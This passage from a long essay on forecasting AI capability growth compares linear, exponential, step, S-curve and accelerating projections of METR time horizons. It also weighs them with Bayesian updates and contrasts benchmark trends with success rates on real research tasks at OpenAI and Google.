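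Anthropic may have found a better way to use AI in research, or its models may have been further ahead during those months. Its baseline may also have been low, which could explain the contrast. If Anthropic has a better method, other companies will probably copy it and speed up too, but if the baseline was low, the acceleration is smaller than it looks and should soon fade from the trend.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam doubts that benchmarks capture the work the loop depends on. He argues that mechanically scored tests favour clear-cut tasks, while real research is messy, and that company data on real tasks show much slower progress than the forecasts imply. METR's own caveat about well-specified tasks gives this argument some support. If models are improving twice as fast at tasks with checkable answers but not at choosing which experiments to run, the human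 part of the work will increasingly limit the pace. Anthropic has not released comparable data, so Naam's evidence comes mainly from OpenAI and Google and can't refute METR's finding about Anthropic.

The loop may also have to make up for slower growth in spending on compute, and Cotra's formula gives a rough idea of how far it could. If software used to provide half of all progress and now improves three times as fast, it would still deliver one and a half times the old overall pace after training compute stopped growing. If experiment compute stopped growing too, researchers would have to find ever harder improvements with the same number of chips, and the pace would hold up only if their AI systems improved quickly enough to make up the difference.

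## Testing which shape the data support

An analyst can test which shape AI progress has followed by fitting several curves to earlier results and comparing how well they predict later ones. A feedback loop or a shortage of chips may be a good reason to expect a certain shape, but neither shows that progress has followed it. Epoch AI ran this kind of test in April 2026 and found strong evidence on most of its measures that progress had sped up, but could not tell whether the pace had changed once or was still rising.

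### Fitting the past and predicting the future

Suppose the true value of an index starts at 0 and rises by one point per period, but errors make the first four measurements 0.3, 0.8, 1.9 and 3.4. An analyst fits a straight line and a quadratic (a curve whose slope changes at a constant rate), then uses each to forecast the next two periods.

| Curve | Typical miss on the first four points | Next forecast (true value 4) | Following forecast (true value 5) |
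|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.25 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Quadratic | 0.02 | 5.5 | 8.0 |

The quadratic fits the past data ten times as closely because it bends to follow the errors, which also makes its forecasts far worse. Comparing the curves only on the data used to fit them would therefore favor the wrong one. The published case for a plateau in 2025 relies on such a comparison.

The held-out data also have to match the question. Nguyen and Fithian held out families of tasks, which tests how well a curve measures each model's ability. Their fits don't use release dates, so the test provides no evidence about how fast ability will grow. An analyst has to hold out later models to test a forecast of that growth.

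The analyst should also choose the measure, its scale, the start date and the length of the forecasts before seeing which curve performs best. With enough freedom to change these choices afterwards, an analyst can make almost any shape perform best.

### Epoch's eight curves

Epoch used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index it built from several maths benchmarks, and another from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. It fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas, t is the number of years since the first observation, and the other letters are constants.

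| Curve | Formula | Assumed growth |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | One pace for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two joined at a break | At most one change of pace |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | Pace rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Pace rises steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Pace rises, depending on p |
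| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Pace rises by a constant factor |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Value becomes infinite at t₀ |

Epoch used an expanding window to compare the curves. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and predicted the scores of later ones. It then added the next model to the training data, refitted the curves and predicted again, repeating these steps to the end of the series.

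At each step, Epoch calculated the root mean square error (the square root of the average squared forecast error) for the next model alone and for all models in the following 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It had chosen the six-month error in advance as its main measure. A shorter forecast would hardly have tested the curves, and a longer one would have left too little data to test them on.

To see whether the top-ranked curve depended on a single model, Epoch removed each observation in turn and ranked the curves again. Any curve that beat the original top-ranked curve in at least 5% of these trials joined the "best-performing" set. In a series of 20 or fewer models, a curve qualifies by doing so once. Epoch describes the check as approximate rather than a formal statistical test, but it prevents one unusual model from eliminating a reasonable curve.

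Across the ECI, time horizons and maths, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. They implied a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by progress two to three times as fast as that of non-reasoning models. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best.

Epoch suggests that WeirdML may differ because it gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, conditions that companies have not focused training on. The WeirdML data also cover only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break. The other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and companies can use reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Progress may have sped up less on tasks that are harder to check.

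Held-out testing doesn't remove the winning curve's advantage of hindsight. By 2026 Epoch knew that reasoning models had been important, but a forecaster in June 2024 would have had no reason to draw a separate line for them. Estimating that line's slope also requires reasoning models from at least two dates, so no one could have used it to forecast until about December 2024. That left time for fewer than three separate six-month forecasts by April 2026.

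### Why accelerating curves did nearly as well

Several accelerating curves also performed well on each measure. A six-month test can hardly distinguish them from a straight line with the right recent slope. Suppose an index is rising at 14 points a year. One curve keeps that pace, while another adds 4 points to the annual rate each year.

| Time ahead | Gain at a constant pace | Gain at a rising pace |
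|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7 | 7.5 |
| 1 year | 14 | 16 |
| 3 years | 42 | 60 |

The difference after six months is half a point. In the data for Epoch's earlier ECI analysis, the confidence interval for Google's Gemini 3 Pro was almost seven points wide. A smooth upward curve can also fit much of the 2024 jump, since both describe slow progress followed by faster progress.

Epoch therefore concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. Its public index has since risen steadily, which favours a single change in pace over continuing acceleration for public models. The cause of that change is also uncertain, because companies began to use more computing power for each answer and more reinforcement learning in training around the time reasoning models arrived. The split between the two groups of models may reflect any of these changes.

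The study also says little about S-curves, because none of the eight candidates approaches a ceiling. The forum post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* did include such a curve. Its author fitted four shapes to METR's task results and found that all four described them about equally well, even though their forecasts were very different:

| Shape on a log scale | One-month horizon, average forecast | 125-year horizon, average forecast |
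|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

The post scores the curves by leaving out individual observations but keeping later models in the data, so it mostly tests how well a curve fills gaps in the past. An expanding window, which fits each curve to earlier models and tests it on later ones, would be a harder test and might separate the shapes better, although Epoch's results suggest that several would remain plausible.

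### How a test can mislead

The number of data points can exaggerate how much evidence there is, because two models built on the same base share many strengths and weaknesses, and two indices can share benchmarks. The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that a common measurement artefact may explain why the 2024 speed-up appears in both the ECI and METR's time horizons, since benchmarks depend partly on the models of their time.

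An analyst can expose this problem by removing related data together. For the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic left out whole families of benchmarks and groups of models. It also recalculated its index as of each past release, using only the data available at the time. If every new model had looked like a break when it came out, the apparent break at Mythos would have meant little. The upward bend remained, but its size varied considerably with the data and method.

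The start date can matter just as much. On the ECI, the speed-up of April 2024 is 1.9-fold if the series starts in December 2021 but 4.7-fold if it starts with GPT-4, so an analyst who wanted to show a dramatic acceleration could choose the later start. But the earlier start relies on ECI estimates from before 2023, which Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* warns are highly uncertain. A result that appears with only one start date should carry little weight.

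METR's data show a similar sensitivity. When the forum post added the older models, back to GPT-2, the series had a visible kink that no single smooth curve described well. In a reply, Korenblit fitted a line with one break and found the break in early 2024. A method that weights statistical models by how well they predict gave the broken line 64% of the weight and the straight line 36%, which he called "a lean, not a clear win".

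More frequent releases can look like faster progress. Suppose a company's technology improves by a steady 12 points a year. If it releases one model a year, its best public model is on average six months old and 6 points behind the company's latest technology. If it releases a model every three months, the average lag is 1.5 points. Switching to the faster schedule therefore adds an average of 4.5 points, or four and a half months of apparent progress.

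Epoch guarded against this by preparing four versions of its data. They used record-setting models, the main numbered releases from three companies, the best score available on each day, and daily values along straight lines between records. The last version removes the effect of frequent releases, because the score no longer stays flat between them. Epoch's broad conclusions held in all four versions.

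Flexible curves are unreliable when noise shifts their constants, as it did with the toy quadratic. The hyperbolic curve is especially prone to this because one of its constants is the date at which it reaches infinity. *Think Fast* (2026) estimated time horizons for models that answer without writing out their reasoning. An exponential fitted the records slightly better than a hyperbola, with an R² of 0.87 against 0.82. When the researchers resampled the data, the hyperbola's fits were far less stable than the exponential's because the date at which it reached infinity moved so much.

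The forum post also fits a curve that reaches infinity at a specific date. That date hardly moved from the range that was assumed before seeing any data. A date taken from such a curve fitted to METR's results therefore reflects little more than an assumption.

### Three months in early 2026

In an essay written in spring 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Todd asks whether the previous three months were the start of an acceleration. Todd read Anthropic's index as showing about six months of progress in the two months between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos.

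Two months was too short to settle the question. On Anthropic's index, the 95% intervals for recent scores are about ten points wide. If errors in different scores are independent, the gain between two models is uncertain by about seven points either way. At Anthropic's lower estimate of the new pace, 28.8 points a year, a lasting change would take about six months to become clear despite errors of that size. Related models probably share some errors, which would shorten the wait, but Todd was right to treat Mythos as a single data point.

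Todd considered four explanations: the result was a fluke, Anthropic had increased training compute by an unusual amount, models were learning general skills that make much longer tasks possible, or AI was already speeding up research. He found the first two most plausible. He argued that the last effect was too small to explain a threefold pace. He thought AI had made researchers perhaps 1.6 times as productive, which would speed up overall progress only about 1.2-fold because research also needs compute.

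Todd also named, in advance, results that would help to settle the matter. He expected Mythos to have an 80% time horizon of about six hours if it was as far ahead as Anthropic's index implied. METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes, which is almost a full doubling short of his figure but still 2.7 times the horizon of Opus 4.6. At a doubling time of four months, that is more than five months of progress in two months. The result therefore supports a jump, though a smaller one than Todd's figure implied.

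Extrapolations from the short window did worse. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* used Anthropic's steepest estimate to give Mythos a 50% horizon of 87 hours. It then calculated that if horizons doubled every month, they would exceed 11,000 hours by the end of 2026, though it called this scenario unlikely and warned against trusting it. By November, second-hand reports put the newest models' horizons at about a working week.

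Revenue and chip prices, two more of Todd's indicators, kept rising. In July the podcast host Wiblin reported in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that Anthropic's revenue had grown over three months at a rate equivalent to 116-fold a year. The cost of renting an older Nvidia chip had risen 50% since December, compared with the 30% Todd had reported. These figures show strong demand, but demand can grow without faster technical progress. Annualising also raises the three-month growth factor to the fourth power, so a 10% overestimate of that factor becomes a 46% overestimate for the year.

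Results from the next models seemed to support a one-off jump. Wiblin noted that progress from Mythos Preview to its successor, Mythos 5, returned to roughly the old rate. He suspected that Anthropic had trained a much larger model sooner than the usual trend would predict, but stressed that he was comparing only two data points. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, also from July, Anthropic reported no dramatic acceleration attributable to AI.

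By September the company was more definite. Mythos 5 scored 159.5 on its index, Opus 5 scored 160.7 and the new Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0. In the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic concluded that the evidence suggested a one-time upward shift of the trend, with no lasting increase in pace. The Mythos models had gained 2.5 points from June to September, or about 11 a year. At 28.8 points a year, they would have gained between six and seven. The difference between those two gains is smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so the claim of a one-off jump was also premature.

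METR's November estimate that Anthropic's index had been rising 1.9 times as fast again suggested a lasting change. It covered about a year, so it is a stronger test than Todd's two months or Anthropic's three. It also counts against the idea that Anthropic had merely caught up in April, since the company's unreleased models kept advancing at the faster pace.

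## One data series projected under each framework

Several shapes were still plausible after Epoch AI's tests, so a careful forecaster has to project more than one. This worked example uses two of METR's January 2026 estimates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, had a 50% time horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, had one of 320 minutes.

Suppose that at the second date the forecaster wants to predict the record horizon a year later and when it will reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. This requires a little hindsight, because METR did not publish an estimate for Opus 4.5 until December and at first put it at 289 minutes.

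### Working out the projections

The horizon rose by 260 minutes in 273 days, or 348 minutes a year. In the linear framework, it rises by another 348 minutes in the next year, to 668 minutes, or about 11 hours. A working month is 10,020 minutes, which is 9,700 minutes longer than the current horizon. At 348 minutes a year, reaching it takes almost 28 years, until 2053.

Under exponential growth, the horizon must double log₂(10,020/320) = 4.97 times to go from 320 minutes to a month (10,020 minutes). METR's fitted doubling time for models since 2023 is 130.8 days. At that rate, the horizon reaches a month after 650 days, in September 2027. One year contains 365/130.8 = 2.79 doublings, so the horizon a year ahead is 320 × 2^2.79 minutes, or about 37 hours. METR's fits since 2019 and since 2024 give two more projections by the same method.

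The two measurements alone are too uncertain to use for estimating a doubling time. They imply 113 days, but METR's 95% intervals run from 32 to 106 minutes for the first model and from 170 to 729 minutes for the second. Taking opposite ends of those intervals gives doubling times from 60 to 400 days. Some of the measurement errors probably cancel because both models attempted largely the same tasks, but a fit to many models is still safer.

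The step-change projection treats the fast growth of 2024 and 2025 as a one-off gain that is now over. The gain remains, but the horizon goes back to doubling every 207 days, the rate in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. At that rate, the horizon doubles 1.76 times in the next year, to 18 hours, and reaches a month in September 2028.

In the accelerating projection, the first doubling takes 130.8 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The finite-time formula gives 1,308 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) days for n doublings. After 365 days, n is 3.1 and the projection is 46 hours. n reaches 4.97 after 533 days, in May 2027. The projection reaches infinity in June 2029, but that date follows from the 10% rate, which is an assumption and not a METR measurement.

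An S-curve needs a ceiling, which cannot be determined from the two measurements. Suppose the ceiling K is 40 hours, a working week, so that the horizon y never reaches a month. On a logistic curve, the ratio y/(K − y) grows exponentially. With both in minutes, it rose sixfold in 273 days, from 60/2,340 to 320/2,080. At that rate it grows elevenfold in the next year, to 1.69, which puts the horizon at 25 hours, or 63% of the ceiling.

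The table lists the projections in order of their one-year values. The February column is for the day Claude Opus 4.6 came out.

| Framework | 5 February 2026 | 24 November 2026 | Reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 6.5 h | 11 h | 2053 |
| Finished step, then doubling every 207 days | 6.8 h | 18 h | September 2028 |
| Exponential, doubling every 196.5 days | 6.9 h | 19 h | July 2028 |
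| S-curve with a 40-hour ceiling | 8.0 h | 25 h | Never |
| Exponential, doubling every 130.8 days | 7.9 h | 37 h | September 2027 |
| Accelerating from 130.8 days | 7.8 h | 46 h | May 2027 |
| Exponential, doubling every 88.6 days | 9.4 h | 93 h | February 2027 |

The finished step and the slowest exponential give almost the same forecasts for different reasons, so it is hard to distinguish them using later time horizons. Their dates also agree with Lee's forecast of month-long tasks in 2028, which used a doubling time of six or seven months.

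The S-curve projection depends almost entirely on the assumed ceiling, so a forecast is incomplete without it. With a ceiling of 400 hours instead of 40, the curve still passes exactly through both measurements, but it rises to 46 hours after a year and reaches a working month in August 2027.

The linear projection depends just as heavily on the scale. Naam reports a rule of thumb that about five points on the ECI correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. The public ECI has been rising by 14 points a year, which makes 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 130 days. If 50% horizons grow at the same rate, a straight line on the ECI leads to the 37-hour forecast rather than the 11-hour one. The rule comes from models that METR had already tested, so its close match with the 130.8-day figure is not independent support for that figure.

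### How exact the dates are

The months in the table are more precise than the data justify. METR's estimate of the doubling time is 130.8 days, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. A doubling time of 107 days gives a one-year forecast of 57 hours and a date of May 2027 for a working month, while 161 days gives 26 hours and February 2028.

Uncertainty about the starting value adds to this. The projection with a 130.8-day doubling time reaches a one-month horizon four months later than in the table if the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 170 minutes, and five months sooner if it was 729 minutes. In the linear framework, an error in the starting value matters mainly because it changes the slope.

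The earliest date also depends on METR's choice of tasks. On its older task set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days rather than 88.6. That difference alone would move the fastest exponential's date from February to May 2027.

All the projected dates for reaching a time horizon of one working month also rely on extrapolating well beyond METR's longest tasks, which take about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading time horizons together with diagnostic plots, especially when a benchmark grows to include longer tasks.

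### What followed

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, above all seven forecasts for that day, but its interval of 5 to 66 hours includes all of them, so the result does not rule out any framework. Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed an estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. Eight hours would have been in the middle of the forecasts, and 20 would have been more than twice the highest.

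The comparison also mixes two versions of METR's method, because the 320-minute starting value predates the March 2026 correction that the 12-hour estimate includes. Becker's 14.5 hours, the older figure for Opus 4.6, is a fairer match for forecasts that start from 320 minutes. Correcting the starting value instead would lower the exponential forecasts by up to 20%. Either way, Opus 4.6 was further above the forecasts than the mixed comparison suggests.

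Errors in task lengths work in the opposite direction. In METR's March note, Barry adjusted for them with four curves and got horizons for Opus 4.6 between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes, well within the range of the forecasts. The same adjustment might also lower the starting value of 320 minutes. On this evidence, Opus 4.6 could have been on trend or far ahead of it.

The 80% horizons provide a second check because they are further from the limit of METR's tasks. Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 42 minutes. Doubling every 130.8 days would have taken it to 62 minutes by the release of Opus 4.6 and to 85 minutes by 7 April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The measured values were about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6 and about 186 for Mythos. Even a doubling time of 88.6 days projects only two hours for 7 April, so Mythos was well ahead of every projection. If the 42-minute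 figure predates METR's correction, which raised 80% horizons, the true lead was somewhat smaller.

These records hardly changed the long-run fits. With data up to April 2026, METR's fitted doubling time was about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023, according to Poleg's site Old/New. In January the figures were 196.5 and 130.8. A fit to many models changes slowly, which keeps a forecaster from overreacting to one model but also means they recognize a real change later.

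The original task set cannot show which one-year forecast is right, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Two rougher figures are available for November 2026. Naam cites an estimate by Todd, based on Anthropic's internal index, that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Faisal gives a second-hand figure of about a working week for the newest models, which is at the top of that range.

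If both figures refer to 50% success, the 130.8-day exponential is the closest projection, at 37 hours. The accelerating curve's 46 hours and the S-curve's 25 hours are also close enough to be plausible. The linear forecast of 11 hours is about a third of the estimates, and the fastest exponential's 93 hours is two to three times as high as them. But Todd's figure assumes that index points still convert into hours as they did before, so it is a weaker test than a direct measurement.

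At 80% success, progress again looks faster. Naam's comparison of benchmarks with OpenAI's internal tasks implies an 80% horizon of about nine hours. By then, the 130.8-day exponential would have reached 4.8 hours, the accelerating curve 6 hours and the 88.6-day exponential 12 hours. This may be because recent models became more reliable as well as more capable, but the conversion from the index is too rough to confirm this.

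### Comparing the frameworks

Each framework is useful over a different span and tends to fail in its own way.

| Framework | What it needs to be true | Time span it suits | Typical error | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, in hours | The horizon gains the same number of hours each year | Up to about four months | Far too low after a year | Records several times above the line |
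| Exponential | Causes of progress keep improving by the same percentage | One to two years | A doubling time from the wrong period | A doubling time that drifts one way for a year or more |
| Finished step | A one-off cause has stopped adding to growth | One to three years after the jump | Mistaking a lasting change for a jump | A year of records that stay on the faster line |
| S-curve | Progress is approaching a real limit | Periods when the limit is close and measurable | A ceiling that is too low | A reliable result above the stated ceiling |
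| Accelerating | AI speeds up research faster than research gets harder | More than about 18 months | A precise date from an assumed rate | Doubling times that stop shrinking |

In this example, the accelerating curve is only 38 days ahead of the exponential with the same first doubling time after three doublings. The two curves differ by a factor of two about 18 months after the start, in June 2027. For a one-year forecast, the choice between them matters less than the error in the starting value.

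The linear framework has already failed its own test, at least when progress is measured in hours. The November estimates have nearly reached the 40-hour ceiling. To keep the framework testable, a forecaster should state the ceiling in advance and count a breach as a failure.

### Weighting and updating

A forecaster who cannot choose between the projections can weight each one by the probability that it is the best description. The starting weights below are illustrative judgments for November 2025. The three exponentials together get 55% because METR found that an exponential fit the data on models from early 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

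When a new result arrives, Bayes' rule says to multiply each weight by the probability of that result under the framework, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 100%. If measurement errors follow a bell curve on a log scale, the multiplier is

e^(−d²/(2s²))

where d is the number of doublings between the forecast and the result, and s is the standard error of the measurement in doublings. The interval for Opus 4.6 spans 3.7 doublings, which makes s about 1. The linear forecast of 6.5 hours was 0.89 doublings below the estimate, so its multiplier is 0.68. For the fastest exponential, d is 0.35 and the multiplier is 0.94.

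The last column shows what the weights would have been if the same 12-hour result had a standard error of only a quarter of a doubling. Columns may not add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Framework | Starting weight | After Opus 4.6 | If the estimate had been precise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5% | 4% | Under 1% |
| Finished step | 15% | 13% | 1% |
| Exponential, 196.5 days | 15% | 14% | 1% |
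| S-curve, 40-hour ceiling | 10% | 10% | 9% |
| Exponential, 130.8 days | 30% | 31% | 22% |
| Accelerating | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Exponential, 88.6 days | 10% | 12% | 57% |

With the actual uncertainty, no weight moves by more than two percentage points. A forecaster who treated the 12-hour measurement as nearly exact would have put more than half the weight on the fastest exponential, whose 93-hour forecast for November now looks much too high. Even a precise measurement would not justify such a large shift, because individual models can be better or worse than the trend. A careful update would add that scatter to s.

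A result is most informative when the forecasts differ by more than the measurement error. The seven forecasts spanned only about half a doubling by early February 2026, so almost any result then would have barely changed the weights. By November they spanned three doublings.

Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gives a real example of a more informative result. He had found some arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling, and such progress might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. METR estimated the horizon of GPT-5, released that month, at 2 hours 17 minutes. Greenblatt concluded that progress was probably somewhat faster than its historical rate, with no very large jumps. METR later raised its estimate to 3 hours 34 minutes, but that is still less than half of eight hours, so his conclusion holds up. His estimated doubling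 time for 2025, about 135 days, is also close to METR's later figure for models since 2023.

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is harder to use in such a calculation. It is evidence against a finished step but doesn't clearly favour accelerating growth over a faster exponential. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, but according to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. A forecaster who agrees with the economists should move weight mainly to the faster exponentials, and one who agrees with METR should move more of it to the accelerating curve.

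### The median and the tails

After the update for Opus 4.6, the weights give these chances that the time horizon will have reached a working month:

| Date | Chance |
|---|---|
| February 2027 | 12% |
| May 2027 | 27% |
| September 2027 | 58% |
| July 2028 | 72% |
| September 2028 | 85% |
| 2053 | 90% |

The median date is September 2027, and the remaining 10% of the probability is assigned to the S-curve, which never reaches the threshold. These steps are artificially sharp because each framework contributes a single date. A fuller mixture would spread each date over several months to allow for errors in the starting value and the doubling time.

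The average date is a poor summary. Without the S-curve, which has no date, the average is January 2029, later than every projection except the linear one. The linear projection has a weight of only 4%, but removing it as well would move the average to November 2027. The median would barely change if the slowest projection gave 2035 instead of 2053.

The median suits plans that are easy to change and for which being early is about as bad as being late. A software company deciding when to start designing a product around month-long tasks could reasonably plan for September 2027 and revise the date as new results come in.

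For precautions, the early tail of the forecast matters more than the median. Suppose a company needs new security controls before models can do a month's work. The controls cost $1 million, and being without them when such models arrive would cost $20 million. The controls are worth having by a given date if the chance that such models will have arrived by then is above 5% ($1 million divided by $20 million). That chance is 12% in February 2027 and 27% in May, so the company should have the controls ready months before the median date.

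An investor who borrows to build data centres may care more about the late tail. If the loan falls due at the end of 2028 and repayment depends on customers buying month-long work from AI, the mixture gives about a 15% chance that AI will still be unable to do that work by then. That may be too much risk for a heavily indebted project, even though the median date is more than a year earlier.

Opus 4.6 should not have changed either decision. It raised the chance of month-long tasks by May 2027 from 25% to 27%, and the chance that they won't arrive by the end of 2028 stayed at about 15%.

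## Checking benchmark trends against real work

Planning around the date when models are forecast to complete month-long tasks assumes that a model with a one-month time horizon can do a month of real work. Most work is less self-contained than METR's tasks and harder to score, so a forecast can be right about the benchmark and still be years too early about the workplace. Data that OpenAI and Google published in late 2026 give a first idea of how large the difference is.

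### What benchmark tasks leave out

METR has listed several ways its tasks differ from real ones, and Witkin bases a critique on that list in *Against the METR graph*. Because a program has to score every answer, few of the tasks are open-ended or call for value judgments. None involves working with or competing against other agents. Few require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish mistakes. Lee adds that in a workplace it can be unclear what needs doing, the goal can change, and people can disagree about whether the job was done well.

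The way tasks are scored probably matters most when comparing benchmarks with real work. An agent that can test its own work can keep trying until it passes. *Review Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a blog post about METR's original paper, predicts that within five years some models will succeed half the time on month-long tasks that let them test their work this way. Its author is much less confident about ordinary software work, where nobody can say for certain that the code is correct. So the tasks that are easiest to put into a benchmark are also the ones that suit AI best.

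METR found that models improved about as fast on its messier tasks as on the tidy ones, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that METR's results are almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. But as Todd notes, none of the messier tasks was as messy as original research.

### How often agents finish real research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported success rates for tasks its researchers had given to coding agents. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes, grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person, and excluded those with unclear results. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

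OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), used a revised method and reported how often agents succeeded on their own:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run, 35% of those to launch one and 25% of those to write code for running finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports success rates of 69% for communication and 58% for analysis.

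With differences that large, a change in the mix of requests can shift the average success rate even if the agents stay the same. If researchers split their requests evenly between monitoring and code for running models, agents would succeed 52% of the time. If monitoring made up 80% of the requests, they would succeed 68% of the time. OpenAI warned that such shifts may explain part of its improvement, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). They could also make improvement look smaller than it is, since people tend to give an agent harder tasks as they come to trust it.

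Google published a similar chart for a single period with its Gemini 4 Argon model. In the accompanying safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google reported that it was automating some parts of AI research but saw no significant acceleration of the whole process.

### Naam's comparison

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam turned these success rates into time horizons and compared them with benchmark-based estimates. At 80% success, he put the horizon on real tasks at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. ECI scores and METR's chart implied horizons of roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which were 41 and 33 times as long as his estimates. The original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the horizon by a factor of more than 100.

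Part of the gap comes from how task length is measured. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam reports estimates that a specialist could be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's task lengths are times for its own specialists, this difference in speed could account for most of the gap on a log scale, leaving a factor of three or four unexplained.

A constant gap would only delay the trend. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months if horizons double every four months. Naam's claim that the gap is growing is therefore more important. Naam's evidence is that OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

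Whether real-task progress looks slow depends on the success rate. METR's curve can be fitted roughly to OpenAI's four percentages by treating the shorter tasks as 2.8 hours long and the longer ones as 5.7 hours:

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |

Measured at a 50% success rate, agents improved on real research almost as fast as on METR's benchmark, but at 80% they hardly improved. These figures are crude because each curve is based on two points and the 80% horizons are far below the task lengths in the data. Still, the faster progress at lower success rates does not depend on the curve. In October, agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long.

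The 80% horizon is also very sensitive to successes that the classifier wrongly counts as failures. If the classifier missed one success in ten, an agent would need a true success rate of 89% to score 80%. On the October curve, the 80% horizon would then appear to be just over a third of its true length, and the 50% horizon about 70%. Barry found a similar problem in METR's own data, where a few failures on trivial tasks distorted the whole curve. Naam's adjustment deals with some errors of this kind, and he reports that the uncertainty does not change his overall conclusions. He has strong evidence that agents are far less dependable on real research than benchmarks suggest, but weaker evidence that they are improving slowly.

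The commentator Richard Hanania, who considers AI a normal technology, welcomed the analysis. A critic had told him that METR's chart and the ECI pointed to very short timelines, and Hanania cited Naam as a reason to think such graphs can mislead.

Past forecasts, however, have mostly underestimated AI progress. In October, Todd scored predictions against the previous 18 months (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). Superforecasters and the public had underestimated the pace most, and AI experts and Todd himself had also been too low. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. By Todd's rule of thumb, what they promised in six months took six to 18 months to arrive.

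Todd and Naam disagree less than their headlines suggest. If something arrives after 18 months instead of six, and the doubling time is four months, the one-year delay amounts to a factor of eight. A small error in a forecaster's dates can therefore mean a large error about what AI can do today.

Another reply is that agents can speed up research without working reliably on their own. Zvi's much more alarmed reading rests on METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has doubled. According to Infobae's account of the assessment, Anthropic staff told METR that they mainly use AI as an assistant. By Anthropic's own count, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, with a person supervising. Infobae notes that none of the measured tasks ran fully autonomously.

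OpenAI's staff also value their unreliable agents highly. In a survey of 101 employees, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team to keep the agents for three months. If the smaller team with agents could do as much work as the full team without them, each remaining person would be about 1.7 times as productive. The question was hypothetical, but the implied gain is far below the twelvefold speed-up in Anthropic's staff polls.

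### METR's less tidy tasks

METR has also tried to measure work that has no pass mark. In July 2026 it introduced the "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder describes in *METR introduces a new metric*. METR compares how much an AI and a person have to spend to achieve the same improvement. The expenditure horizon is the budget below which the AI is cheaper and above which the person is cheaper.

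METR's test was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR used interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates to calculate that each further 1% cut took about 16 hours of a person's work, or $2,500. Most of that time went into ideas that failed. METR stressed that the figure was very uncertain.

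Six AI models then tried to improve on a recent record, each with a budget of up to $10,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, which would buy 22 hours of human work at METR's assumed rate. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle, though many were not very original.

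Twenty-two hours is fairly close to the best models' time horizons on METR's ordinary tasks, although the two measures are not directly comparable. The speedrun is open-ended, but anyone can time a training run, so it has an exact score. Models also designed evaluations for METR's November update, but these had no exact score, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Together, the two tests suggest that agents do better when the method is open-ended than when the goal is unclear.

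### Several shapes at once

Different measures of the same technology can follow very different curves:
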